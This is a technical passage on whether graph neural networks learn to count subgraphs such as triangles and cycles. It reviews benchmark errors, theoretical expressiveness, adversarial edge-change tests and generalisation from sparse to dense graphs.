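PPGN illustrates how much depends on the choice of weights. The triangle formula above multiplies $A_{uv}$ by the number $c$ of common neighbours, entry by entry. A ReLU unit can do this by computing $\max(0,\ c - M(1-A_{uv}))$ with a large constant $M$, but the result is wrong as soon as two nodes without an edge have more than $M$ common neighbours. A different setting of the weights computes $A^3$ by matrix multiplication and divides its trace by 6, which is exact on graphs of any size. The same holds for 4-cycles, where the entrywise route has to approximate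 $c(c-1)/2$ with a piecewise linear function, while

$$\frac18\Big(\operatorname{trace}(A^4) - 2\sum_{u,v}(A^2)_{uv} + \sum_{u,v}A_{uv}\Big)$$

needs only matrix products and sums.

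## How accurately do trained networks count on graphs like their training graphs?

Experiments test whether training finds the weights that a theorem guarantees exist. Researchers generate random graphs, compute the true counts with an ordinary algorithm, train a network on some of the graphs and test it on others from the same source. Chen and colleagues did this for eight architectures, using both patterns that can be counted according to their theorems and patterns that cannot.

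They used two sets of 5,000 graphs. Each graph in the first set has 10 nodes, and each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability 0.3. For the second set, they generated random regular graphs with 10 to 30 nodes and five or six neighbours per node. They then deleted as many edges from each graph as it had nodes, so its nodes no longer all had the same degree. They trained on 30% of each set, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the other half. They repeated the training with five random seeds. The table gives the best of the five results for seven of the networks, as the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true counts.

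| Network | Triangles, random graphs | 3-edge stars, random graphs | Triangles, thinned regular graphs | 3-edge stars, thinned regular graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GIN | 0.12 | 0.00016 | 0.47 | 0.00037 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Spectral network | 0.093 | 0.0024 | 0.39 | 0.024 |
| 2-IGN | 0.098 | 0.00054 | 0.26 | 0.012 |
| PPGN | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00004 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.000085 |
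| LRP | 0.00016 | 0.000022 | 0.00025 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The spectral network passes messages between nodes two steps apart as well as between neighbours. 2-IGN stores a vector for every pair of nodes, but it is only as powerful as 2-WL, which is equivalent to colour refinement. Some networks' errors vary a lot between seeds. For example, 2-IGN's median error for triangles on random graphs is 0.99, ten times that of its best seed.

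These scores can be converted into errors in triangles using the variances. On the random graphs the triangle counts have a variance of 7.3, so a model that always guesses the average has a root mean square error of 2.7 triangles. The error is 2.2 for GCN, 0.95 for GIN, 0.03 for LRP and 0.0006 for PPGN. These graphs have only about 3.2 triangles on average, so GIN is not counting them, although it accounts for most of the variance, partly because graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles.

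The networks rank differently on stars, where GIN's typical error is 0.22 on graphs that average 23 stars, so at least about four in five of its predictions round to the correct count. GCN's typical error is 12 stars, compared with 18 for always guessing the same number.

PPGN does much worse on the induced counts of the diamond and the triangle with a tail, which 3-WL cannot determine. Its best errors on the random graphs are 0.021 for the diamond, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.4 diamonds, and 0.007 for the triangle with a tail. LRP's errors are 0.0006 and 0.00008, respectively.

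### Adding, averaging and normalising

The gap between GCN and GIN on stars comes from how they combine messages. GIN adds up the neighbours' vectors, while GCN gives them weights that depend on the degrees:

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(t)}}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\Big).$$

Suppose that every node starts with the value 1 and has the same degree $d$. GCN's sum then has $d+1$ terms, each equal to $1/(d+1)$, so it equals 1 for any $d$. A hexagon has no 3-edge stars and a clique on six nodes has 60, yet GCN gives every node in both graphs the same vector. One GIN layer separates the two graphs, because its neighbor sums are 2 in the hexagon and 5 in the clique.

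In the random graphs, neighbours differ in degree, so the weights don't cancel exactly and GCN keeps some information about degrees. This lets it explain a little over half the variance of the star counts. GIN can compute each degree in one layer, so its small internal network only has to learn the function $d(d-1)(d-2)/6$ for degrees 0 to 9.

The normalisation does not explain GCN's errors of 1.8 and 2.6 on the thinned regular graphs. GCN can output the average count for every graph, which would give an error of about 1, so its trained weights do worse on new graphs than a constant prediction.

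Some versions of GraphSAGE average the neighbours' vectors, but Chen and colleagues used one that processes them one after another with a recurrent network. Such a network can keep a running count, and this version has the smallest star errors on both sets. Its triangle errors are about as large as GIN's, since it too receives only the neighbours' vectors.

LRP also has to correct for averaging. The version in the experiment works on the 4×4 table of edges among a node and three of its neighbours. Its average over node orders gives the share of neighbour triples that form the pattern. That share falls when the node gains neighbours that aren't part of the pattern, so LRP multiplies the average by a factor learned from the node's degree. The diamond and the triangle with a tail each have a node connected to the other three, so each fits completely into one table.

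### Counts at every node

Huang and colleagues set a harder test, in which networks must predict the count at each node, and later papers have reused it. Its 5,000 graphs are again split into 30% for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing, and average 18.8 nodes and 31.3 edges. Chen and colleagues' recipe for thinned regular graphs gives averages of 18.75 and 31.25, so the graphs very probably come from that recipe, in which no node has more than six neighbours.

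The next table combines their results with those from *On the Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025), which introduced HOD-GNN, a network that uses derivatives in place of marks. This table gives normalised absolute errors, which can't be compared with the squared errors in the first table.

| Network | Triangles | 4-cycles | 5-cycles | 6-cycles | Diamonds | 4-cliques |
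|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 0.3515 | 0.2742 | 0.2088 | 0.1555 | 0.3114 | 0.1645 |
| Message passing with random-walk features | 0.0645 | 0.0264 | 0.0746 | 0.0578 | 0.1008 | 0.0905 |
| ID-GNN, one mark | 0.0006 | 0.0022 | 0.0490 | 0.0495 | 0.0454 | 0.0026 |
| Nested GNN, one mark | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0402 | 0.0439 | 0.0392 | 0.0045 |
| GNNAK+, a subgraph network | 0.0004 | 0.0041 | 0.0133 | 0.0238 | 0.0112 | 0.0049 |
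| HOD-GNN | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | 0.0068 | 0.0222 | 0.0195 | 0.0055 |
| PPGN | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | 0.0071 | 0.0015 | 0.1646 |
| I²-GNN, two marks | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0028 | 0.0082 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |

The errors in the cycle columns closely match the theorems. The guarantee for one mark covers 4-cycles but not 5-cycles, and the errors of ID-GNN and Nested GNN are about twenty or more times larger on 5-cycles than on 4-cycles. PPGN and I²-GNN can count all four lengths, and their errors stay below 0.01.

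To check that the second mark is responsible, Huang and colleagues removed only that mark from I²-GNN. The error on 5-cycles rose from 0.0028 to 0.0426 and on 6-cycles from 0.0078 to 0.0465, close to the errors of the networks built with one mark. On 4-cycles, where one mark is enough, it rose only from 0.0015 to 0.0021.

When the same networks predict the count for the whole graph, the gap disappears. On 5-cycles ID-GNN scores 0.0070 and I²-GNN 0.0098, and on 6-cycles they score 0.0182 and 0.0237. Huang and colleagues suggested that the one-mark networks might have exploited statistical regularities, or might be able to count these cycles at the level of the whole graph. Zhang, Gai and colleagues later proved that they can, though this doesn't show that the trained networks do so.

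The theory explains the results for 4-cliques less well. 3-WL cannot count 4-cliques, and PPGN's error on them is almost identical to that of plain message passing. Networks with one mark cannot count them either and are weaker than 3-WL in general, but their errors are about 40 to 60 times smaller than PPGN's.

This is probably because the researchers matched the subgraphs to the pattern. For 4-cliques, they gave each node a subgraph containing only itself and its neighbours. The network then has to find triangles among at most six neighbours, and colour refinement separates all graphs with five nodes or fewer. It can fail to distinguish two neighbourhoods only when the central node has six neighbours, and the average degree in these graphs is about 3.3. So one mark is nearly enough on this benchmark, though not in general. PPGN could also separate nearly all of these graphs in principle,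 but none of its layers isolates a neighbourhood, and it did not learn another way to count the cliques.

### Following a counting procedure

Researchers call this kind of fit algorithmic alignment. A network is well aligned with a task if some algorithm for it breaks into steps that match the network's layers, so that each small learned function only has to be simple. GIN is aligned with counting stars because the algorithm takes each node's degree, applies a one-variable function and adds up the results. PPGN is aligned with counting triangles because one matrix product gives the number of common neighbours for each pair of nodes.

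Huang and colleagues prove their positive results by writing out the messages step by step, and the procedure gets longer for longer cycles. To count the 6-cycles at a node, I²-GNN has to compute one number and subtract three corrections for walks that overlap themselves. One of these corrections takes three rounds of messages. Several rounds also multiply two values, which the small networks inside each layer can only approximate. This may be why I²-GNN's error is about 27 times larger on 6-cycles than on triangles, although the theorem covers both.

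HOD-GNN computes derivatives of a trainable message-passing network with respect to its inputs and supplies them as features to a second network. Such derivatives can count closed walks. For example, if a network without non-linear units outputs $A^3x$, where $x$ holds one number per node, the derivative of node $v$'s output with respect to $v$'s own input is $(A^3)_{vv}$, the same count of closed walks that marking $v$ gives.

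Derivatives can replace marks because marking a node means changing its input. If the network's activation function is smooth, a Taylor series recovers the effect of that change from first- and higher-order derivatives. ReLU is piecewise linear, so its second and higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Eitan and colleagues compared ReLU with the smooth function SiLU, which is the version in the table. The error on 6-cycles was 0.0380 with ReLU and 0.0222 with SiLU, and on 4-cliques it was 0.0293 with ReLU and 0.0055 with SiLU.

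Most of the gain in accuracy comes from first derivatives. The error on 6-cycle counts falls from 0.1555 without derivatives to 0.0275 with first derivatives and 0.0223 with second derivatives. Third and fourth derivatives give no clear further improvement.

The starting weights also help, because Eitan and colleagues set them so that the first derivatives correspond to the number of closed walks of each length from each node, scaled down for longer walks. Before training begins, the network therefore already has most of what it needs to count triangles.

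### When a low average error hides wrong counts

Eitan and colleagues treat a normalised error below 0.001 as low enough for rounding to give exact counts. If the normalised error is $\varepsilon$ and the true counts have standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean absolute error is $\varepsilon\sigma$. At most a fraction $2\varepsilon\sigma$ of the predictions can then be off by 0.5 or more and so round wrongly, because a larger fraction would push the mean above $\varepsilon\sigma$.

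If $\sigma = 2$, an error of 0.001 guarantees that predictions for at least 99.6% of nodes round to the correct count, so up to about 190 of the benchmark's 47,000 test nodes could still be wrong. At 0.01, a looser level that Eitan and colleagues also highlight, up to 4% could be wrong.

Few results in the table pass the 0.001 threshold. All the subgraph networks pass it on triangles, as do PPGN and HOD-GNN. PPGN also passes it on 4-cycles, and I²-GNN passes it on 4-cliques. No network passes it on 5-cycles or 6-cycles.

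Rare patterns make a poor model look good. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the nodes lie in exactly one copy of a pattern and the rest in none. A model that answers zero everywhere has a mean absolute error of $q$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so its normalised error is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

If 2.6% of the nodes lie in a 4-clique, a model that answers zero for every node would score 0.16. Message passing and PPGN score 0.1645 and 0.1646 on 4-cliques, consistent with both having learned to answer roughly zero for every node.

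On molecules, too, message passing does no better than a model that ignores its input. Huang and colleagues also trained the networks on 16,200 molecules from the ChEMBL database, which average 21.5 atoms, 0.06 triangles and 0.03 4-cycles. If no atom lies in two of these rings, a model that always answers zero would have an error of about 0.09 on triangles and 0.075 on 4-cycles. Message passing has errors of 0.13 and 0.078. Its triangle error is lower on molecules than on the synthetic graphs, where it is 0.35, but that doesn't show that it counts triangles better on molecules.

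For 5-cycles and 6-cycles, a network can have a low average error and still be far off on the nodes with the highest counts. The number of nodes falls roughly exponentially as the count rises, so high-count nodes are rare in training and contribute little to the average. Huang and colleagues sorted the synthetic test nodes by their true count and found that the other subgraph networks' errors rose steeply with the count, while I²-GNN's stayed almost constant. Huang and colleagues infer that I²-GNN has fitted something close to the real counting function. The near-constant error supports this more strongly than the low average does, because a network that only fitted the common cases would go wrong first on the rare high counts.

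### Supplying the counts as input

The random-walk features in the table are a partial version of giving a network precomputed counts. For each node they list the probability that a random walk, which moves to a neighbour chosen at random at every step, is back where it started after two steps, three steps and so on. For three steps the probability is

$$2\sum_{\{u,w\}} \frac{1}{d_v\,d_u\,d_w},$$

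where the sum runs over the pairs $u, w$ that form a triangle with $v$.

This counts the triangles at $v$, but gives each one a weight that depends on the degrees of its nodes. The network can use $d_v$ but cannot identify which neighbours lie in the triangles, so in general it can't remove the weights exactly. Adding these features cuts the triangle error from 0.35 to 0.06, while HOD-GNN, which starts from unweighted walks, reaches 0.0008.

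*Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing* (Seiffarth, 2026) goes further with a network called ShareGNN. An ordinary layer applies the same weights to every node, while ShareGNN looks up a weight by the node's label, or by the labels of two nodes and the distance between them. For the counting benchmark, an ordinary algorithm computes the labels in advance. Four of the network's five parallel parts use the number of cycles of length 3, 4, 5 or 6 through each node, and the fifth uses degrees.

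Seiffarth trained networks to predict counts for whole graphs, so their errors are not directly comparable with those in the node-level table. With a separate network for each pattern, the mean absolute error was 0.0019 on triangles and 0.0051 on 6-cycles, compared with 0.0064 and 0.0154 for the best competing networks. A single network trained on six patterns at once had errors of 0.0033 and 0.0078.

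ShareGNN's errors are the lowest in that comparison, but its input already included the number of cycles through each node. It only had to add these counts and divide by the cycle length, while the competing networks had to find the cycles. It is therefore more surprising that ShareGNN's errors are not even lower.

The lookup may be one reason. It treats the label only as an identifier, so the network learns separate weights for nodes in two triangles and nodes in three. Training has to make these weights proportional to the counts, with few examples of high counts. A count that never occurs in training has no trained weight. An ordinary network that receives the count as a number and sums it over all nodes would need only one correct weight.

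Supplying counts makes sense when the goal is to predict something else, such as a property of a molecule that depends on its rings. Good results with supplied counts show only that the network can use them, so they aren't evidence that it can count.

### Comparison with ordinary algorithms

On the benchmarks above, whose graphs have at most 30 nodes, a trained network saves no work over exact counting. The stronger networks are also slower than message passing. Huang and colleagues measured 2.1 milliseconds for a batch of 256 graphs with message passing, 20.6 with I²-GNN and 35.3 with PPGN. A learned counter could be useful where exact counting takes too long, on very large graphs or for larger patterns.

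In *BEACON*, Najafi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) benchmark ten counting methods, including the exact algorithms ESCAPE and EVOKE, the sampling method MOTIVO, and learned models such as PPGN and I²-GNN. They conclude that ordinary algorithms count efficiently on very large graphs but struggle with patterns of more than six nodes, and that learned methods can handle larger patterns but need a lot of training data and are often inaccurate on small, dense graphs. The benchmark's own patterns have only two to five nodes, because some of the algorithms support nothing larger and because computing true counts for larger patterns is infeasible on large graphs. It therefore tests the weaknesses of learned methods more directly than their supposed advantage on larger patterns.

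Najafi and colleagues also object that a learned counter has little practical use on a graph that does not change. Such a graph needs counting only once, and training a model on it requires at least some of the true counts. Anyone who can compute those has little need for the model. A learned counter is therefore useful only if it can train on one collection of graphs and then work on others.

Database researchers study a related problem, in which the pattern can have up to 32 nodes, the nodes carry labels and the graph can have over a billion edges. They usually score an estimate by its q-error, the factor by which it is too high or too low. If the true count is 100, estimates of 50 and 200 both have a q-error of 2.

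In *Algebraic Subgraph Counting* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ASC, a method that uses no learning, was on average more than ten times as accurate as the best learned method, FlowSC, in about the same time. The margin varied between graphs. On Yeast, a graph of 3,112 nodes, ASC's average q-error was 3.24 times lower than FlowSC's.

ASC picks a tree that connects all the pattern's nodes and counts its homomorphisms with the same recursion as message passing. This overestimates the true number for two reasons, and ASC corrects for each:

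- The tree leaves out some of the pattern's edges. ASC estimates their effect with matrix products and by checking which combinations of nodes actually share an edge.
- A homomorphism can send two pattern nodes to the same graph node. ASC samples homomorphisms in the parts of the graph where this can happen and estimates what share of them avoid it.

FlowSC follows the same recursion with learned functions, so it too is aligned with a counting algorithm, but it has to learn both corrections from patterns with known counts. Guo and colleagues point out that known counts are hardest to obtain for the patterns that most need an estimate. One of their tests was to count the 32 factorial ways to map a 32-node clique onto itself. Two leading exact algorithms did not finish within two hours, while ASC took 7.11 seconds and was off by a factor of 1.98.

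Sampling methods also have weak spots. Fastest, the leading one, is nearly perfect on Yeast for small patterns but begins to fail at 16 nodes. On a YouTube network with 1.1 million nodes and patterns of 32 nodes, it fails entirely, while ASC's error stays low. In the main comparison, Guo and colleagues could score the methods only on patterns that an exact algorithm counted within 30 minutes, or two hours on the two largest graphs. The averages therefore exclude the patterns that are hardest to count exactly, for which an estimate would be most useful.

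## Do accurate networks still count correctly when the graphs change?

The benchmarks in the previous section test each network on new graphs from the same source as its training graphs. A network that has learned to count should also be right on graphs from other sources, because the number of triangles in a graph does not depend on where the graph came from. To check this for PPGN and I²-GNN, Campi and colleagues changed a few edges in graphs whose subgraphs the networks had counted correctly, and tested networks on dense graphs after training them on sparse ones. In both experiments, networks that were accurate on graphs like those they were trained on often miscounted.

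For the edge changes, Campi and colleagues generated 5,000 graphs with 30 nodes in three communities. Two nodes in different communities share an edge with probability 0.1, and two nodes in the same community with probability 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the community. If the communities are equally large, the graphs average about 70 edges and 21 triangles. They used 30% of the graphs for training and half for testing, and trained each network five times from different starting weights. The networks predicted induced counts for the whole graph. The table gives their mean absolute errors on unchanged test graphs, with GIN for comparison.

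| Pattern | GIN | PPGN | I²-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2.6 | 0.014 | 0.0069 |
| 4-clique | 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.0031 |
| Diamond | 4.4 | 0.38 | 0.058 |
| 4-cycle | 6.3 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Triangle with a tail | 15 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

On triangles, both stronger networks have errors far below the 0.5 needed to round to the wrong count. On 4-cycles the margin is much smaller, since an error of 0.25 is already half of that. On paths with three edges the errors were 2.7 and 1.5, so few predictions were right even before any edges changed, and Campi and colleagues left that pattern out of the edge-change test.

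### Searching for the edges that break a prediction

The test looks for the most damaging edges. For each trained network, Campi and colleagues took 100 test graphs on which the prediction rounded to the true count and ran the following search on each:

1. Consider every graph that differs from the current one by one added or deleted edge. A graph with 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, so there are 435 such graphs. To save time, the search can draw a random sample of them that favours edges between high-degree nodes.
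2. Work out the true count for each of these graphs and run the network on it.
3. Keep the graph on which the network's error is largest.
4. Repeat from that graph until the number of changes reaches a limit.

The limits were 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the average number of edges, or roughly one, four, seven and eighteen edges.

The second step needs an exact count for hundreds of graphs at a time, but it doesn't have to recount the whole graph. If someone adds or deletes the edge between $u$ and $v$, only copies of the pattern that contain both nodes can appear or disappear. All the nodes of such a copy lie within $d$ steps of $u$, where $d$ is the largest distance between two nodes of the pattern (1 for a triangle, 2 for a 4-cycle). So it is enough to count inside that neighbourhood before and after the change. If $S$ and $S'$ are the neighbourhood before and after, then

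$$C(G') = C(G) + C(S') - C(S).$$

Nodes a, b and c form a triangle, and a fourth node d is joined to c. Adding an edge between a and d creates one triangle for each neighbour they share. They share only c, so the triangle count rises from one to two.

A changed graph counts as a failure only if the network's prediction rounded to the correct count before the change and to a wrong one after it. The error must also have more than doubled, which excludes predictions that were already close to rounding wrongly, such as one whose error rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The standard is still strict, because a network fails if it outputs 20 triangles where there are 21.

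The search picks the worst single change at each step, so it can miss combinations of changes that would do more damage together. The failure rates are therefore lower bounds, and a rate of zero means only that this search found no failures.

### Three sets of allowed changes

Adding edges usually changes the true count, sometimes by a lot. A network might then fail only because the right answer lies outside the range it met in training. To separate this from other causes, Campi and colleagues ran the search with three sets of allowed changes:

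- any added or deleted edges, up to the limit;
- only changes that keep the true count the same;
- only changes that keep every copy of the pattern in place and create no new ones.

The last set is smaller than the one before it, because a change can destroy one copy and create another. For example, the triangle with a tail has two induced 2-edge stars, a–c–d and b–c–d. Deleting the edge between b and c leaves the path b–a–c–d, where b–a–c replaces b–c–d, so the count is still two.

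For triangles, the two restricted sets are the same. Adding an edge can only create triangles and deleting one can only destroy them, so any single change that keeps the count also keeps the triangles. The search checks the condition after every step, and on average 205 of the 435 possible first steps pass under either rule. For these restricted searches, Campi and colleagues followed the ten worst graphs at each step instead of one.

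They summarise each search in one score, the share of graphs on which it succeeded, averaged over the limits from 1% to 25%. A score of 1 would mean that about one changed edge was enough to break every prediction. The score in brackets comes from giving the same changed graphs to the networks trained from other starting weights.

| Allowed changes | Network | Triangles | 4-cycles | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
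| Any | PPGN | 0.18 (0.10) | 0.95 (0.87) | 0.95 (0.86) |
| Any | I²-GNN | 0.20 (0.17) | 0.88 (0.63) | 0.72 (0.46) |
| Same count | PPGN | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.92 (0.84) | 0.93 (0.73) |
| Same count | I²-GNN | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.76 (0.40) | 0.41 (0.10) |
| Same copies | PPGN | 0.09 (0.05?) | 0.85 (0.58) | 0.90 (0.59) |
| Same copies | I²-GNN | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.66 (0.23) | 0.38 (0.08) |

The paper prints 0.50 for the entry with the question mark, which is probably a misprint for 0.05. The two restricted searches are the same for triangles, and a changed graph is unlikely to fool other networks more often than the network it was built to fool.

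### What kind of change causes the failures

The search found failures in I²-GNN's triangle counts only on graphs whose true count had changed. This is what one would expect if the network detects triangles correctly but has learned to convert what it detects into a count only over the range of counts in its training data.

The failures on triangles also took many changes. Campi and colleagues separately analysed the graphs that made all five trained copies of a network fail, but only where the 500 searches found at least 25 of them. For triangles, I²-GNN reached that number only when the limit on changes was 10% or more, and PPGN only at 25%. These are not small changes, since adding 18 edges to an average graph puts it about 2.4 standard deviations above the training average, where roughly one training graph in a hundred would lie.

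PPGN's failures on 4-cycles and diamonds are different, because changing about one edge was often enough to make all five copies miscount. I²-GNN is in between. On these two patterns it reached the threshold at 5% when any change was allowed, but only at 25% when the count had to stay the same. A single trained copy of I²-GNN fails much more easily, with a score of 0.76 for 4-cycles, but other copies often count the same graph correctly, so these failures come partly from chance in a single training run. PPGN's failures are mostly common to all five runs, so they probably come from the architecture or the training graphs.

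The patterns differ partly because the networks counted some of them more accurately to begin with. I²-GNN's average error on 4-cycles was 0.25, so another 0.25 would make a typical prediction round to the wrong count, while its error on triangles would have to grow about seventyfold. But this can't be the whole explanation, because its error on diamonds was only 0.058, which has to grow almost ninefold, and the search still succeeded on most graphs.

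Campi and colleagues also compared the graphs that fooled all five copies with the originals. When any change was allowed, the pattern counts spread further towards extreme values, and at limits of 10% and above the average count shifted significantly for almost every pattern. When the count had to stay the same, the changed graphs tended to have more edges. The search therefore often moves a graph away from the training distribution in count or density, so the apparent sensitivity to a few edges is partly the same problem as testing on a different kind of graph.

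### Which failures contradict a theorem

No theorem says that PPGN can count the patterns on which it scores 0.95, so these scores are less serious than they look. PPGN has the power of 3-WL, and Lanzinger and Barceló proved that 3-WL cannot compute the induced count of any pattern with four nodes. PPGN fails despite a guarantee only on triangles, and those failures are much rarer, with a score of 0.18, or 0.09 when the triangles stay in place.

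The theorem doesn't explain PPGN's failures on 4-cycles and diamonds either. The pairs of graphs that PPGN cannot separate may be very rare among random graphs with 30 nodes, so other weights might well have given the right answer on most of the changed graphs. We therefore can't tell from these failures whether PPGN lacked the expressive power to count correctly on these graphs or training failed to find the right weights.

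I²-GNN is the better test, because Huang and colleagues proved that it can count every connected pattern with three or four nodes. Since there are finitely many graphs with 30 nodes, a large enough network can count these patterns correctly on every graph the search can reach, using one set of weights. The trained networks were right on the graphs where the search started, but not on all the graphs it could reach. The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be, and the trained ones may have been too small.

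In five attempts, training on 1,500 graphs from one source did not find weights that reach the full power of the architecture. Campi and colleagues conclude that training algorithms cannot find such weights, but the experiment does not show whether more graphs, or more varied ones, would have been enough.

### From sparse graphs to dense ones

The second experiment uses graphs with 10 nodes. Each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability 0.3 in the sparse set, as in one of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, and with probability 0.8 in the dense set. The sparse graphs average 13.5 edges and the dense ones 36, a difference of more than seven standard deviations, so no training graph has nearly as many edges as a typical dense graph.

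Campi and colleagues compared four setups: training and testing on sparse graphs, training on sparse graphs and testing on dense ones, training on sparse graphs and retraining only the last layers on dense ones before testing on dense graphs, and training and testing on dense graphs. The table gives the mean absolute errors. The average true counts can be calculated from the edge probability.

| Network and pattern | Average count, dense graphs | Sparse to sparse | Sparse to dense | Last layers retrained | Dense to dense |
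|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangles | 61 | 0.0058 | 2.98 | 0.059 | 0.0091 |
| PPGN, 4-cycles | 10 | 0.059 | 5.40 | 0.29 | 0.040 |
| PPGN, diamonds | 83 | 0.10 | 20.0 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 61 | 0.0027 | 3.25 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| I²-GNN, 4-cycles | 10 | 0.035 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 0.028 |
| I²-GNN, diamonds | 83 | 0.020 | 6.75 | 1.56 | 0.30 |

PPGN's triangle error is about 500 times larger on dense graphs than on sparse ones. The dense-graph error is about three triangles, which is only about 5% of the average count, while always predicting the best constant would give an error of about 11. The sparse training graphs average just 3.2 triangles, so the network also has to output counts far above almost all of those in its training data.

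On the other hand, one can do better without looking for triangles at all. If someone places $m$ edges at random among 10 nodes, the expected number of triangles is

$$120 \cdot \frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{45 \cdot 44 \cdot 43},$$

because there are 120 possible triangles and 45 possible edges. On the dense graphs this formula, which uses only the number of edges, would be off by a little under two triangles on average. Both networks do worse than that. So the 5% error isn't evidence that they were still counting triangles approximately, since a rough sense of how crowded the graph is would give the same accuracy.

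Relative errors are larger on other patterns. PPGN's relative error is about a quarter on diamonds and averages more than 100% on 4-cycles, partly because some dense graphs contain very few induced 4-cycles. On 4-cliques, where the average count is 55, I²-GNN is off by 21 and PPGN by 7.9. Of the two, only I²-GNN has been proven able to count 4-cliques, and it was more accurate than PPGN on the sparse graphs.

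Networks can also miscount on denser graphs when the correct answers are small. Stars with three edges become rarer as induced subgraphs when the graph gets denser, falling from 7.8 to 3.4 on average, so most of the correct answers lie well within the training range. I²-GNN's error on them still rose from 0.08 to 3.1, which is almost as bad as always answering zero, and PPGN's rose to 5.5, which is worse than always answering zero.

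The values inside the network change too. Two nodes have 0.7 common neighbours on average in the sparse graphs and 5.1 in the dense ones. If PPGN learned something like the ReLU construction described earlier, the constant it subtracts could be large enough for the sparse graphs but too small for the dense ones. This is only one possible explanation, since Campi and colleagues did not examine the weights.

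Training a network to predict something other than raw counts can narrow the range of its answers. Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025), in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation*, argue that raw counts vary so much between small and large graphs that networks trained on them generalise poorly. They instead train networks to predict a score between −1 and 1, which measures how much more or less often a pattern occurs than in random graphs with the same degrees. But this is a different task from counting, and bounding the output does not prevent unfamiliar values in earlier layers.

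### Retraining only the last layers

Both networks turn a graph into a vector, then feed it into a small ordinary neural network that outputs the count. The error on dense graphs could come from either part. To find out which, Campi and colleagues trained the networks on sparse graphs, then kept the part that produces the vector unchanged and retrained only the final network on dense graphs.

Most of the error disappeared. PPGN's triangle error fell from 2.98 to 0.059, so at least 88% of its predictions must round to the right count. That error is far below what the number of edges alone would allow, so the vector carries information about the triangles themselves, even for graphs much denser than any in training. Most of the failure was in the step from the vector to the predicted count.

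Retraining only the last layers removed part of the error, but training the whole network on dense graphs gives an error of 0.0091, about six times lower. Across all eight patterns and both networks, errors were 3 to 19 times higher after retraining only the last layers than after full training. Campi and colleagues infer that the vectors have less separating power than the theorems guarantee.

The higher error shows that the vector is a worse starting point for counting in dense graphs than one trained for the purpose, but it doesn't show that the information is missing. Separating power only requires that graphs with different counts get different vectors, however slight the difference. That difference may be hard for a small network to turn into a count, especially with only 1,500 examples to learn from. A direct check would be to look for two dense graphs with different triangle counts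 and the same vector.

The retrained network's success is also limited, because its new layers learned from dense graphs with known counts. A network that had learned a general way to count triangles would not have needed that training.

### Later and related tests

Campi and colleagues presented this work at a workshop in 2023 and revised it in July 2024. It covers two architectures and graphs with at most 30 nodes. No one appears to have repeated the edge-change test on subgraph counts since, and the nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

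The method builds on *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021). That paper attacked NeuroSAT, a message-passing network that predicts whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. As with counting, the changes to each problem left the correct answer known. On formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 89.1% of the time. Random changes lowered this to 86.4%, and changes chosen to mislead the network lowered it to 50.0%.

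A search can find a bad graph even if bad graphs are rare, and Campi and colleagues report no comparison with random edge changes. Their scores show that changing a few edges is usually enough to cause a wrong count, but not how often a user would encounter one by chance. Counting does have an advantage as a test, because a proof shows that suitable weights exist for I²-GNN, whereas Geisler and colleagues could not rule out that NeuroSAT lacked the power to solve its problem.

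Geisler and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on examples that a search has altered to mislead it. They trained NeuroSAT for ten more rounds with 5% of the training formulas altered, and the gains were small. Accuracy on formulas altered to mislead the network rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, while training on 10% more ordinary formulas gave 49.6%. For formulas with 50 to 100 variables, it rose from 39.4% to 44.4%. Accuracy on unaltered formulas also rose slightly, though it fell from 66.1% to 63.7% on one external collection. Campi and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a next step for counting, where it should be easier to apply because the update rule gives the exact count for every altered graph with almost no extra computation.

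*Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test, in which networks had to decide whether a directed graph has a given property, such as every node having exactly one outgoing edge. The test covered 16 properties and nine kinds of readout, all on the same version of ID-GNN, which adds cycle counts at each node to the input of GIN. For each property, it used two sets of graphs without the property, one drawn at random and one made by changing one or two edges in graphs that have it.

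Networks trained and tested on the random graphs were mostly accurate, and near-perfect on properties about how many edges enter or leave each node. When the same networks were tested on the pairs that differ by one or two edges, their accuracy on those properties fell to around 50%, which is chance. A random graph usually violates such a property many times over, so a network can learn to spot large violations without learning the exact rule. The best results on these pairs were 85% for one property and 81% for another.

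Training on the close pairs helped in some cases. Nearly every readout then got close to 100% on whether each node has at least one incoming edge. But every readout stayed at about 50% on total orders, in which the edges rank all the nodes in a single line. Che and colleagues do not prove that their network can decide all 16 properties, so some of these failures may occur because the network cannot express the property. The test graphs also had up to ten more nodes than the training graphs, so the tests changed graph size as well as one or two edges.

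For subgraph counts, the corresponding experiment would be to train I²-GNN on pairs of graphs that differ by one edge but have different 4-cycle counts, then repeat the search. If the failures became rare, the original training graphs would be a large part of the cause.

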